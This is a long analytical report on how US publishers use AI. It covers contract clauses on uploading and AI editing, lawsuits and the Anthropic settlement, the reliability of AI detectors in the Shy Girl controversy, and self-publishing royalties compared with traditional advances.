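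Much could depend on what "internal" means. A publisher's enterprise version of ChatGPT or Claude normally runs on computers that the publisher doesn't own. The publisher would call it internal because only its staff can use it, while an author might object that the manuscript has gone to another company. The clause does not include the sandboxing that the Guild requested. An author could settle most of this by allowing only tools whose supplier has agreed in writing not to train on the manuscript and to delete it after a set period.

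The wording also affects what an author could sue for. The uploading clause is only a promise, and if the publisher breaks it, the author can usually claim only for actual loss. The baseline clause limits the licence itself, since the publisher "acquires no rights" to the reserved uses. A publisher that goes beyond its licence may be infringing copyright as well as breaking the contract. Authors could strengthen the uploading clause by adding that the publisher has no right to copy the manuscript into an AI tool.

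### Four uses of AI under the clauses

Suppose the contract for *The Tide Clerk*, the imaginary novel, contains all three clauses, and nobody has asked the author for permission. The table shows how the two April clauses would apply to four things the publisher's staff might do.

| Use of AI | Uploading clause | Editing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting the manuscript into a public chatbot for back-cover copy | Barred | Does not apply |
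| Putting the manuscript into an enterprise tool for back-cover copy | Probably escapes | Does not apply |
| Generating the copy from a synopsis alone | Probably escapes | Does not apply |
| Sending the author revisions that an AI tool suggested | Barred if staff put the manuscript into a public chatbot | Barred if the editing is substantial |

Pasting the novel into a public chatbot is a clear breach, even with training switched off, because the author has to agree to the upload itself. A company policy against it, such as the refusal that HarperCollins's lawyers reportedly gave some editors, doesn't excuse the publisher, since a publisher is normally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs. The clause has two gaps that a few extra words would close. It refers to "the Work" without adding "or any part of it", so a publisher might argue that three chapters don't count. It also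 doesn't mention freelancers, although a court might well treat a copywriter whom the publisher hired as acting for the publisher.

The enterprise tool is probably allowed because it is not consumer-facing, and the baseline clause allows internal AI tools for marketing. Simon & Schuster has said its staff have such tools, so this may be the usual arrangement at large publishers. The manuscript is safer in an enterprise tool than in a public chatbot, but the author has no promise that anyone will check the marketing copy or tell them that AI wrote it.

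The clause only covers uploading the book, and publishers' staff often write their own synopses, so they could probably put a synopsis into even a public chatbot without breaking the clause. If the author wrote the synopsis, staff following the April statement would still ask first, because it also covers prompting a chatbot with an author's works.

The uploading clause keeps the manuscript private, but it was never meant to make the copy accurate, and it could even make false quotations more likely. A copywriter who has no enterprise tool, obeys the clause and still wants a chatbot's help will have to give it just a synopsis, from which it can only guess at the novel's sentences.

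If the dispute is over revisions, the publisher might argue that it only proposed changes and the author made them. That argument would be weak if an editor had a chatbot rewrite a whole chapter and sent it back as tracked changes, because editors ordinarily work by proposing changes. It would be stronger if the tool had only listed possible plot holes and the editor had written the notes. The publisher might also cite the exception for internal tools, but courts usually let a specific term override a general one, and the editing clause deals specifically with editing.

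Accepting an AI-written revision could also put the author in breach. Another Guild clause requires authors to disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript they submit and to limit it to a trivial amount, or to 5 percent. Five percent of a 90,000-word novel is 4,500 words, about one long chapter. The US Copyright Office also expects applicants to identify AI-generated material that is more than trivial, so the copyright registration could be wrong too. Requiring publishers to label AI-suggested revisions might therefore help authors more than a ban they cannot check.

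These clauses come too late for a manuscript on submission. An agent who sends an editor a novel implicitly permits the editor to read and consider it, but it is unclear whether that permission covers having a chatbot summarise it. The agent could settle this with a sentence in the covering email.

### Narration, translation, artwork and the best practices

The Guild began drafting AI clauses in 2023. In March it recommended one against AI training, and in June it added others requiring the author's written consent for AI narration, translation and cover art (Authors Guild, 2023). Publishers Weekly reported at the time that the Guild wanted to stop AI replacing human creators. The Guild argued that resisting the temptation to save money by replacing them would benefit the whole industry. It now also recognises that, without AI, some books would never become audiobooks or appear in as many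 languages.

The current versions let a publisher correct a human narrator's recording with AI. They also let a translator use AI as an aid if the result is still substantially human work and the translator checks and approves every word. The audio and translation clauses are for contracts that give the publisher those rights, so an author who keeps the translation rights and sells them abroad would need similar terms in each foreign contract. These clauses should be easier to enforce than the April ones, because the public can hear a narration or read a translation, while an upload leaves no trace outside the publisher and the AI company.

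The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (autumn 2026) deals mostly with AI detectors and undisclosed AI use. Elsewhere the Guild describes the document as guidance on transparency about publishers' "use of AI and AI detectors", so it is relevant to the Wired complaints too. But best practices are voluntary, so an author who wants an enforceable rule about uploads still has to get it into the contract.

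### What authors and agents have obtained

Publishers don't have to accept these clauses. According to the Guild's model contract, authors and agents may request them, and publishers are free to adopt them. The Guild also acknowledges that most trade publishers haven't yet settled on how to handle AI rights.

Most of the known limits that authors and agents have won concern AI training. The Mary Sue's *Authors Band Together To Address AI Concerns in Publishing Contracts*, from around the time of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, quotes an illustrator thanking the novelist Jay Kristoff for getting limits on AI written into contracts. It also reports, second-hand, that a famous author's negotiations had stalled because a major publisher wanted to train AI on their work. By June 2025 many contracts had clauses intended to keep books out of training data, according to Rioghnach Robinson, who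 writes young adult novels.

There is much less evidence that agents now obtain promises about uploading or AI editing. According to Bransford's summary of the Wired feature, authors could not get publishers to promise not to use AI, which suggests that broad requests have failed. But agents rarely publish the terms they negotiate, so a bestselling client may have better terms that outsiders don't know about. Authors who have already signed can ask for an amendment, but they have less bargaining power than they did before signing.

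### The open letter of June 2025

On 27 June 2025 more than 70 authors, including Dennis Lehane, Gregory Maguire and Lauren Groff, published an open letter to the Big Five and other American publishers on Literary Hub. Besides the demands about staff and audiobook narrators, they asked publishers to promise that they "will never release books that were created by machines". They also asked them not to release books written with AI tools built on copyrighted work without consent or payment.

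Robinson, one of the organisers, was most worried that publishers would generate their own books to compete with those of their authors. Two federal judges had just ruled in favour of AI companies in lawsuits over training. Robinson told Veltman (2025), for *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*, that publishers were the next "and possibly last" line of defence.

The main demand would not have prevented the problems authors later described to Wired, because a publisher could refuse to release machine-written novels and still have a chatbot write every back cover. The demand not to replace staff even "partially" comes closer to preventing them, since writing back covers is part of a copywriter's job.

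NPR asked all five companies for comment, and only Simon & Schuster replied by the deadline. Its spokesperson, Susannah Lawrence, said the company took the concerns seriously and was protecting its authors' intellectual property, but she did not commit it to meeting any of the demands.

None of the five appears to have made the requested pledge since. The closest were two replies to Wired in October 2026, in which Hachette opposed AI for creative work and Simon & Schuster described its ban on unapproved tools. An executive can change these company policies without asking any author, whereas a publisher needs the author's agreement to change a contract clause.

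### What can an author do about bad marketing copy?

An author who finds a false quotation needs the publisher to remove it quickly, which a lawsuit would not achieve. The practical course is to send the editor and agent a picture of the copy, point out that the quoted lines are not in the final text, and ask for corrections wherever they appear.

The complaint does not need to mention AI. The author probably can't prove that a chatbot wrote a line, and the publisher can dispute it for weeks, but the publisher can't easily dispute a search showing that the line isn't in the novel.

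If the publisher refuses to correct the copy, the author's legal options are limited. Contracts generally leave marketing to the publisher and give the author a right of consultation at most. An author who had a right to approve the copy but wasn't given the chance could claim breach of contract, but would still have to prove lost sales, and nobody knows how many readers one bad line put off. Getting out of the contract would be harder, because courts normally require a serious breach. Proof that staff had uploaded the manuscript without permission might not help much either, because the upload and the false quotation cause separate harms.

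Copyright law is of little use here, because an invented line copies nothing from the novel. American law gives some visual artists a specific right to object when someone distorts their work, but gives novelists no equivalent.

A defamation claim is possible in extreme cases, though few authors would want to sue the company that is still selling their novel. In a 1991 case over a magazine profile of the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson, the Supreme Court held that altered quotations could be defamatory if they materially changed the meaning of what the speaker had said. The false words would also have to damage the author's reputation. A racist remark presented as the author's own view might do that, but a weak sentence about the sea wouldn't. An author could also try federal false-advertising law, arguing that the copy misdescribes the book, but would have to show harm to their sales or reputation.

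A contract term would deal with the problem better. The publisher could agree to check every quotation against the final text, show the author any copy that contains quotation marks, and correct mistakes at its own expense by a fixed deadline. The author could enforce those promises without proving who or what wrote the copy. A publisher might refuse to let an author approve hundreds of advertisements, but it would struggle to justify not checking six quotations. The Guild's AI clauses contain no such term, so the author's agent would have to draft one.

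## Can publishers fairly use AI while suing AI companies and cancelling authors' books over it?

One author accused publishers of "feeding at both sides of the trough" by collecting "massive settlements" from AI companies while using AI themselves, The A.V. Club reported. Authors can also complain that publishers have cancelled books over suspected AI use while their own staff use it. The two complaints rest on different facts, so one could be fair even if the other isn't.

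### The publishers' lawsuits

In September 2026, authors had at least 15 ongoing lawsuits against AI companies, and publishers had filed about 10 of their own, according to a Publishers Weekly article excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Book Publishers Warming Up to the AI Industry?* (2026).

Hachette and Macmillan sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 5 May 2026. Their co-plaintiffs are the novelist Scott Turow and three educational and academic publishers, Elsevier, Cengage and McGraw Hill. Their press release, *Publishers and Authors File Class Action Lawsuit Against Meta and Zuckerberg* (2026), calls the suit the first AI case brought by major publishing houses. The plaintiffs allege that Meta downloaded millions of books and journal articles from pirate sites, then copied them again to train its language model, Llama, and that Zuckerberg personally authorised this. They want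 damages and an order to destroy the copies.

The case moved from New York to California in September. According to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge* (2026), the publishers asked the court on 14 October to assign it to Judge Vince Chhabria, who is managing other suits over Meta's AI training, and Meta agreed that the cases were related. The first trial in that group should start on 3 May 2027.

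Chhabria already ruled for Meta in June 2025, in a suit that thirteen authors had brought over the training of Llama. He accepted Meta's fair use defence after the authors failed to produce evidence that the training had hurt the market for their books (PayAuthors, *Kadrey v. Meta*, 2026). The publishers are trying to supply that evidence. In their complaint, they call Llama "an infinite substitution machine" and describe a writer who released three books in three months and left an AI prompt in the published text. The press release doesn't identify which company's tool that writer used, so the example is better evidence about AI in general than about Llama.

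Hachette, Elsevier, Cengage and Turow also sued Google on 14 July (Katz, 2026, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*). They allege that Google trained Gemini on works that publishers had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Scholar for other purposes (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*).

Penguin Random House, HarperCollins and Simon & Schuster are not plaintiffs in either case. HarperCollins's owner, News Corp, has sued the AI search company Perplexity, but over news articles, and months after licensing its archive to OpenAI, according to AdExchanger's *Why News Corp Is Both Suing*. So anyone who accuses "publishers" of suing AI companies while using their products needs to specify which ones.

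### Who gets the Anthropic money?

The remark about massive settlements must refer mainly to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in 2025. Authors Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought that case. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on copyrighted works was fair use, but left a jury to decide the claims over more than 7 million pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*. Anthropic settled two months later, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026.

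Publishers share the money because the class includes anyone who owns the exclusive right to reproduce a listed book, and trade contracts normally give publishers that right. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) put the list at 482,460 works, of which rightsholders had claimed 91.3 percent by April. Class members give up their claims over Anthropic's past piracy and copying, but they can still sue over Claude's output and anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025.

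For trade and university press books, the author and publisher split the settlement money equally by default, Publishers Weekly (2025) reported. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) traces this to a common contract term that has them share whatever they recover from a copyright suit. An author whose rights have already reverted keeps everything. After legal fees and costs, about $1.378 billion remains for 440,490 claimed works, or $3,127 per work, so an equal split would give the author and publisher about $1,564 each.

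These payments add up to a large sum for a publisher with thousands of listed books, though they are small for an author with only one. The British publisher Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, which would bring it about $21 million. If the payment for every claimed work were split equally between author and publisher, publishers would receive about $689 million, though reverted rights and separate arrangements for textbooks will change the total. Several appeals followed the approval, and no payments seem to have gone out by early September, so publishers had probably not yet "got" this money when the author complained.

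Many authors resent the split for reasons unrelated to how publishers use AI. They wrote the books, and some lost their payment because a publisher never registered the copyright. One author complained on social media that a publisher had failed to register three of their books but would still collect half the money for the two it did register. In September the Authors Guild asked publishers to give up their claims on books long out of print and to compensate authors for unregistered ones.

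### Licences and Google's e-book feature

Publishers also earn money by licensing books to AI companies. In 2024 HarperCollins became the first of the Big Five to disclose that it had licensed books to train AI. For each book whose author agreed to take part, the buyer paid $5,000 for three years' use, and HarperCollins and the author each received half. The buyer was reportedly Microsoft, and the deal covered selected older nonfiction, according to CLMP's *AI 101 Series, 6*, a guide from an association of literary presses. The Authors Guild is suing Microsoft and OpenAI over AI training, and a decision is likely in early 2027.

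On 27 August 2026 Google launched Expert Intelligence, which lets people who buy an e-book from Google Play ask questions about it or turn it into quizzes and infographics. It covers more than 100,000 English-language titles, mostly nonfiction, from publishers including Macmillan and Penguin Random House. *La nueva herramienta de IA de Google consigue el beneplácito* (Militot, 2026) reports that answers come from the book instead of from training data. Nihar Malaviya, head of Penguin Random House, praised the requirement to buy the book first. Mary Rasenberger, head of the Authors Guild, also welcomed the feature.

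The table sets out the reported position of each Big Five company.

| Publisher | Suing over training (Meta and Google cases) | Known deals with AI developers | AI tools reported in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette | Meta and Google | None reported | Unnamed tools for "operational" work |
| Macmillan | Meta | Google's e-book feature | NOA, then Gemini |
| HarperCollins | Neither | Training licence, reportedly with Microsoft | Claude, ChatGPT, Jasper |
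| Penguin Random House | Neither | Google's e-book feature | Marketing and demand forecasting, according to its parent |
| Simon & Schuster | Neither | None reported | Unnamed enterprise tools |

### Objecting to the copying while buying the product

The publishers suing Meta anticipated the charge of inconsistency, writing in their complaint that the facts were "not a referendum on AI technologies". Philip Moyer, the chief executive of McGraw Hill, said there was a vibrant market in which AI companies could license books, and Cengage's chief executive said the company fully embraced AI's potential in education. On this view, publishers object to how Meta got the books, not to software that writes, so they can sue Meta and still use other companies' AI tools without being inconsistent.

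This is a good defence of the HarperCollins licence and Google's e-book feature, because in both cases the publisher agreed to the use of the books. The Authors Guild also calls licensing "the path forward", so it can hardly object to licensing in principle.

This defence is weaker for the chatbots that publishers' staff use. In April the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* said that developers had trained all the major models on pirated, unlicensed books, and that anyone who uses one is "supporting a product based on the theft of authors' works". The advice was for authors, but a publisher that buys a thousand licences supports the product more than a novelist with one subscription does.

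The Guild's claim is broader than the public evidence. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) notes Anthropic's statement that its commercially released models were not trained on any part of the two pirate libraries in the case, though the statement covers only those two collections. But Alsup and Chhabria both ruled for the developers on training itself, so a publisher that takes no position on training can buy Claude and point out that a federal judge found the training lawful.

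Hachette and Macmillan can't easily use that defence. In their press release, they object to more than piracy. They argue that Meta also did harm by using books as training material "without consent or compensation", because this destroyed a legitimate market for licences. If that is right, it applies to every developer that trained on books without a licence. Macmillan has been trying to bring in Gemini, which Hachette says Google trained without permission. Macmillan isn't part of the lawsuit against Google, and it may have assurances from Google that outsiders haven't seen. Without them, it is buying the same kind of product that its own lawyers call unlawful in the case against Meta. Hachette may be in the same position, depending on which tools its staff use.

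There is a tension here, but people often sue companies whose products they need, and a publisher that refused every leading model would do little to change how developers train them. The Guild, the largest American authors' organisation, doesn't ask authors to refuse them either. It considers research and outlining with AI "generally permissible" despite what it says about theft, and it praised Google's e-book feature six weeks after Hachette sued Google over Gemini. If it is hypocritical to buy from an accused company, then the Guild and many authors are hypocritical too.

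Maris Kreizman makes a version of the charge in Literary Hub that is harder to answer because it concerns permission. Macmillan's lawyers decided that Kreizman's first book could not use screenshots from television programmes without clearance, and Kreizman ended up spending about $50,000 on photographs. Publishers expect authors to ask before using other people's work, and they expect the same of Meta. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, employees at three of the Big Five told Wired that their companies had brought in AI tools without authors' consent.

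Legally, a publisher can use an AI tool and sue Meta without contradicting itself. It has a licence to its authors' books, whereas Meta had none, and putting a manuscript into a closed enterprise tool doesn't train a model. But if a publisher argues in court that creators deserve to be asked before AI companies use their work, its own authors can reasonably expect it at least to tell them when it uses AI on their books.

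Hachette has also faced legal claims from a freelance artist, who alleged that it used AI to derive covers for Sandra Brown's novels from his artwork. A New York judge dismissed the claims in July because the artist had not shown that the covers were substantially similar to his work, according to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*.

### *Shy Girl*

The complaint about rules concerns how publishers treat authors suspected of using AI. Hachette published Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in Britain in the autumn of 2025, and its Orbit imprint planned an American edition for April 2026. Readers alleged online that AI had written it. In March, a New York Times reporter brought Hachette evidence suggesting that the text was AI-generated. Later that day, Hachette announced that after "a thorough and lengthy review of the text" it was cancelling the American edition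 and ending sales in Britain.

Ballard denied using AI to write the novel. She told the Times that someone she hired to edit it had used AI.

The Authors Guild said Hachette had not disclosed, among other things, the evidence it received, how it carried out the review or whether Ballard had a chance to respond. The review finished on the day the reporter called, so it can only have been lengthy if it began earlier. It may have, since the online allegations appeared before the call. Hachette could settle this by giving the dates of the review.

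Hachette may have been entitled to cancel even if Ballard's account is true. In a standard contract, the author promises that the text is original, which the Guild takes to mean that a human created it. The publisher may be able to end the contract if the manuscript contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI-generated text. An author can break this promise unknowingly if someone else added AI-written sentences to the manuscript. The details would depend on Ballard's contract, which isn't public.

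Several other books have run into similar trouble. Marketplace's *AI (still) has the publishing industry in a tizzy* (2026) cites Jerry Falade's crime novel, whose deal collapsed in July amid questions about AI. In May, readers reported that the detector Pangram had scored a winning story in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize as 100 percent AI-generated, but the prize's organisers and the magazine Granta, which published the story, stood by it and said detectors were imperfect.

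### How reliable are AI detectors?

An AI detector looks for statistical patterns that are more common in language models' writing than in people's, such as predictable word choices and an even sentence rhythm. It can miss AI writing (a false negative) or flag human writing as AI (a false positive). False positives are more dangerous for authors, who could lose a contract because of one.

The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* (2026) tested five detectors for false positives in May. The Guild pasted ten of its own articles into each detector. All ten were published in 2022 or earlier, before AI writing tools were widely available, so a perfect detector would have scored them all at zero.

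| Detector | Lowest and highest AI score | Average | Articles scored above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% to 0% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Originality.ai | 0% to 1% | 0.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Grammarly | 0% to 9% | 1.6% | 0 of 10 |
| ZeroGPT | 5.3% to 76.3% | 39.0% | 4 of 10 |
| Sidekicker.ai | 71% to 100% | 87.2% | 10 of 10 |

The results depended heavily on the detector. ZeroGPT gave the Guild's obituary of Joan Didion a score of 66 percent, and Sidekicker.ai was useless. But ten short news items from one organisation are a small sample, and none was fiction. The Guild also didn't test any AI-written text, so a program that labelled everything "human" would have matched Pangram's perfect result.

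Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three detectors available in June for both kinds of error. It used 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each and AI-written passages from three leading models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai, which had done well on the Guild's articles, flagged 16 of the 165 human-written fiction passages, or about 10 percent. All three detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a simple prompt. When Epoch gave the models five samples of an author's work and asked for an imitation, the detectors missed between one and five of the 99 fiction passages and about a quarter of the scientific ones.

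Other researchers disagree about how well detectors work in general. The computer scientist Patrick Traynor and colleagues concluded that current detectors were neither effective nor robust (University of Florida, 2026). Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reported more favourable results from a test that included passages from novels. The results may differ partly because Traynor was interested in scientific papers, where Epoch's imitations also escaped detection most often.

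Even a very good detector can mislead a publisher. A detector that makes no errors on 165 fiction passages could still have a true error rate of nearly 2 percent. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written novels, and a publisher uses it on 1,000 manuscripts, of which AI wrote 20. It would wrongly flag about 10 of the 980 human-written manuscripts. If it also caught 19 of the 20 written by AI, roughly a third of the authors under suspicion would be innocent.

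Testing a novel in pieces creates a similar problem. A 90,000-word novel contains 180 passages of 500 words. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 84 percent. One flagged passage is therefore very weak evidence of AI use, but dozens would be unlikely to occur by chance.

None of these tests covers the situation Ballard described, in which a person writes a novel and an editor runs parts of it through AI. Epoch didn't test text that people and AI had written together. Even a correct detector result wouldn't show whether Ballard or the editor had used the AI, though drafts from before the edit might.

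The Guild advises publishers to disclose their methods, let the author respond, and never cancel a contract based only on accusations or detector scores. It says that cancelling on those grounds alone would be a material breach of contract. This is an authors' organisation's view of the law, and a court would look at the wording of the contract, but the practical advice is sound. Nobody has shown that Hachette relied on a detector alone.

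### Is a novel different from its back cover?

Publishers have good reasons to be stricter about a novel than about its marketing copy. The novel carries the author's name, and readers buy it partly because they believe that person wrote it. The author has also promised that the text is original, and copyright doesn't protect AI-generated passages. Back-cover copy is unsigned, and few readers wonder who wrote it. A publisher can cancel an AI-written novel and still use AI to write back-cover copy without breaking any principle it has stated.

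The usual defence of AI-written copy, that nobody has signed it, doesn't apply to invented quotations. Readers will assume that a line in quotation marks on the back cover comes from the novel. If a chatbot invented it, the publisher has presented AI-generated prose as the author's own, which is what it forbids authors to do. One sentence is far less serious than a whole book, and the publisher may have done it by accident.

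Revisions are a bigger problem, because they can end up in the novel. Nobody would call it authorship when an AI tool spots a missing comma. If the tool points out that a character is in two cities on the same day, the author still has to write the solution. But if an editor has a chatbot rewrite the scene and the author accepts the changes, the novel contains AI-generated text, as *Shy Girl* does if Ballard's account is right. The main difference is that Ballard says she hired her editor herself, whereas here the publisher supplied one.

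People in the industry disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. Keith Riegert, president of the Stable Book Group, told Publishers Weekly that he avoids AI for selecting titles and designing covers but uses it for developmental editing, which deals with plot, character and structure. The Guild warns authors that an entirely AI-generated plotline may break their promise of originality. An author who adopted a new plot from an AI-assisted editorial letter could therefore violate the contract while following one publisher's normal practice.

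In that situation the publisher would have a poor case for cancelling the book, since its own employee supplied the text. But a reader or foreign publisher might run the finished novel through a detector, get a correct positive result and blame the author. The US Copyright Office has also begun asking some authors to clarify their use of AI, according to Friedman, and an author can't answer accurately without knowing what the editor did.

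Commercial risk may explain publishers' rules better than any theory of authorship. Friedman told Marketplace that publishers and agents were trying to work out how much AI help an author can use before the book is likely to cost them more than it earns. A publisher can lose a lot of money on a novel that readers reject as AI-written, but usually not on an AI-written back cover, unless someone notices that its quotations are false.

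### Do more authors use AI than anyone reports?

Publishers also counter that more authors use AI than is reported. This is plausible, because an author who admits it may lose a contract. Literary agents have told the Guild that they are receiving more submissions that are clearly AI-generated. But those submissions come from people looking for a deal, many of whom will never get one, so they are weak evidence about authors the Big Five already publish.

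The available figures don't establish how common AI use is among authors. Most freelance authors in the 2026 industry survey said they avoided AI completely, but authors who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond. A publisher could provide a rough estimate by running a large sample of recent novels through a good AI detector and publishing the results with the detector's error rates, but none seems to have done so.

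If publishers are right, they have more reason to check manuscripts and ask authors directly about AI use. But being right wouldn't justify hiding their own use of AI, and it wouldn't count against an author who wrote every word and then found an invented quotation on the jacket.

### Would disclosure be enough?

The complaint about money is mostly unfair to the three publishers that aren't plaintiffs in the Meta and Google cases, but partly fair to Macmillan and possibly to Hachette. The complaint about rules is justified when publishers' staff put AI-generated text into a novel, or into quotation marks, without telling the author, but not when they use AI for ordinary marketing copy. Publishers expect authors to disclose AI-generated text and may cancel a book if they don't, yet no Big Five company is known to promise its authors the same disclosure.

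Disclosure would correct most of that imbalance. Before an author decided whether to accept revisions, the publisher would need to say which passages an AI tool had written or rewritten. A general statement that staff "may use AI" would not help, because the author still couldn't tell which sentences to reject or what to tell the Copyright Office. For marketing copy, the publisher would only need to say that AI had helped write it and that someone had checked the quotations. Publishers that use detectors should tell authors which ones they use and show them the evidence before cancelling a book.

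Hachette's distinction between operational and creative uses is a start, but an author can't learn from that policy how AI was used on a particular book. More detailed records would take some work, but Simon & Schuster already limits staff to approved tools, and an editor who pastes in a paragraph rewritten by AI can note that in a comment in a few seconds.

Some authors would still be unhappy even if they knew which model wrote their back-cover copy, because they believe that every major model was built on stolen books. Their contracts may give them no right to refuse AI-written copy.

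## Would these authors do better without a traditional publisher?

Authors who dislike how their publisher uses AI can take their next book elsewhere. The A.V. Club reported that one of them told Wired that publishers were outsourcing everything to a machine and asked, "Why can't an author do that themselves?"

The argument works only if publishers have handed most of their work to AI, authors can use the same tools just as well, and what publishers still do is worth less than their share of sales.

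People at the publishers still do some of the work. For example, nobody has described AI replacing the staff who persuade bookshops to put a novel on the front table.

Authors can use the same AI tools as publishers, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and they would recognise an invented line in the back-cover copy. But many don't want to use them. In a 2025 survey of 258 British novelists, about 8 percent used AI to edit their text and 43 percent felt "extremely negative" about doing so, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. An author who leaves because a publisher used a chatbot is unlikely to want one as a replacement. The main attraction of leaving is choosing a human editor and copywriter, but the author would have to pay them, and freelancers can use AI secretly too.

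### What a publisher supplies

AI makes the writing tasks much cheaper for an author working alone, but it does little for the rest.

| What a publisher supplies | What an author could do instead | Does AI make it cheaper? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | Use savings or crowdfunding | No |
| Editing | Hire a freelancer | Partly, if the author accepts AI editing |
| Marketing copy | Write it or hire a copywriter | Yes |
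| Printing | Print on demand | No |
| Shop distribution | List the book with a distributor | No |
| Publicity contacts | Hire a publicist | Only the letters |
| Foreign rights | Sell them through an agent | Translation, but not finding a publisher |
| Legal cover | Pay a lawyer and an insurer | A little |

The Authors Guild has compared a publisher to a venture capitalist because it takes the financial risk, which a chatbot can't do. A chatbot can write to a television producer, but it doesn't have a publicist's contacts. It also won't pay libel damages, although it can point out a passage that might be libellous.

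Printing has become easier for reasons unrelated to AI. Amazon prints a self-published paperback when a customer orders it, so the author pays nothing up front. A large print run is harder to manage. In autumn 2026, tariffs, fuel prices and the closure of a major printing plant in New York disrupted publishers' schedules, and some books missed their release dates (Bransford (2026), in *Major agency resigns from AALA over ethics changes (This week in books)*). A self-published author with 20,000 hardbacks on order would have had to deal with those disruptions alone.

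Foreign rights don't always depend on the American publisher. JABberwocky (2025), the literary agency of the fantasy writer Brandon Sanderson, handles the foreign rights to his story collection *Tailored Realities*, which has separate publishers in the United States, Britain and Spain. A bestselling author whose agent stays with them could keep selling books abroad after leaving their American publisher.

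### How many ebooks would replace a $100,000 advance?

Suppose the imaginary novel *The Tide Clerk* sells for $9.99 as a self-published ebook. Apple Books, Barnes & Noble Press and Kobo would each pay its author 70 percent, or $6.99 a copy, at the rates the Authors Guild listed in 2026. Amazon also pays 70 percent, but first deducts a delivery charge of $0.15 per megabyte, according to the *Digital Book Pricing Page* of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), its self-publishing service. For a two-megabyte file, that leaves the author $6.78.

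A traditional publisher normally pays the author 25 percent of what it receives for an ebook. If it also receives 70 percent of the price, the author gets $1.75 a copy, about a quarter of the self-publishing royalty. The number of self-published sales that would match a $100,000 advance is

$100,000 ÷ $6.99 ≈ 14,300 copies.

Commission and costs barely change the number of sales a self-published author needs to match the advance. The agent's 15 percent commission cuts the $100,000 advance to $85,000, but a self-published author has to pay for editing, a cover and advertising. If those cost $10,000, the author needs about 13,600 sales to end up with the same amount.

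The publisher would have to sell about 57,000 ebooks before the author's royalties covered the advance. After that, it would have to sell four times as many copies as the author could alone for the author to earn as much. But an author who sells only 2,000 copies alone makes about $14,000 before costs, whereas an author with a publisher keeps the whole advance even if the book sells poorly. A bestselling author offered a $1 million advance would have to sell about 143,000 ebooks alone to match it, before costs.

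A self-published author's earnings also depend on the ebook's price. On 7 July 2026, Amazon raised the price limit for its 70 percent royalty from $9.99 to $12.99 (Amazon KDP's *eBook List Price Requirements*). Above that limit it pays 35 percent. An author who charged $14.99, as the big publishers often do for new novels, would get $5.25 a copy, less than at $9.99.

Leaving a publisher also makes an author more dependent on retailers. Lynch (2026) reported in *Unpaid by Barnes & Noble Press?* that some self-published authors had waited most of a year for their money.

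### Why print changes the comparison

Amazon pays self-published authors 60 percent of the price of a paperback that costs at least $9.99, minus printing. The rate drops to 40 percent, also minus printing, if a shop or library orders the book through a distributor. Printing a 300-page novel costs $4.60, according to Amazon KDP's *Print Book Pricing Page*. The traditional royalty in the Authors Guild's model contract is 7.5 percent of the price. The table compares a $9.99 paperback with one at $21, Penguin Random House's price for a novel in the *Dungeon Crawler Carl Series*.

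| Paperback price | Traditional publisher | Self-published, sold by Amazon | Self-published, sold by a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.99 | $0.75 | $1.39 | Nothing (40% doesn't cover printing) |
| $21 | $1.58 | $8.00 | $3.80 |

For shop sales, a traditional royalty pays more per copy than self-publishing at any price below about $14. Above that, self-publishing pays more, but the author has to get shops to stock the book. Shops can order it through Amazon's distribution option, but no sales representative asks them to take 20 copies. Shops also expect to return books they can't sell, and the Authors Guild says returns often reach 35 to 50 percent. A publisher absorbs the cost of returns, but a self-published author who printed 10,000 copies for shops could get 4,000 back.

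Hardbacks narrow the gap most. The standard royalty starts at 10 percent of the price and rises to 15 percent after 10,000 copies. Bulk Bookstore lists *A Parade of Horribles*, a recent bestselling hardback, at $32, so an author would earn $3.20 a copy at first and $4.80 later. About 23,300 hardback sales would earn out the $100,000 advance, compared with 57,000 ebooks. At the $4.80 rate, the author would earn as much from about three hardbacks as from two self-published $9.99 ebooks.

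### Selling only the print rights

Because self-publishing has its biggest advantage in ebooks and publishers have theirs in bookshops, some authors sell a publisher only the print rights.

Matt Dinniman self-published *Dungeon Crawler Carl*, a comic fantasy about an alien game show, in 2020. According to Conquer Books' *Author Case Study*, he had sold several hundred thousand copies before agents approached him, and he would sell the print rights only if he could keep the ebook rights. Ace, a Penguin Random House imprint, agreed. By December 2025 the series had sold more than six million copies (Olson, *How a Dungeon Crawler Took Over the World*, 2026). In one week of May 2026, Dinniman's hardbacks ranked 1st, 12th and 15th on a bestseller list published by WTOP (2026).

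Ace can't take credit for all of that. When Dinniman asks fans how they discovered the series, about 75 percent say they heard the audiobook first. But he told Olson that those fans "want something physical", which a publisher is good at supplying.

In January 2026, another bestselling author, the thriller writer Freida McFadden, sold Poisoned Pen Press, a Sourcebooks imprint, the English-language print rights to three hardbacks, according to Publishers Weekly. Few authors can get such terms, because a publisher that buys only print rights gives up the ebook income. Dinniman could refuse a normal contract because he was already making money without one.

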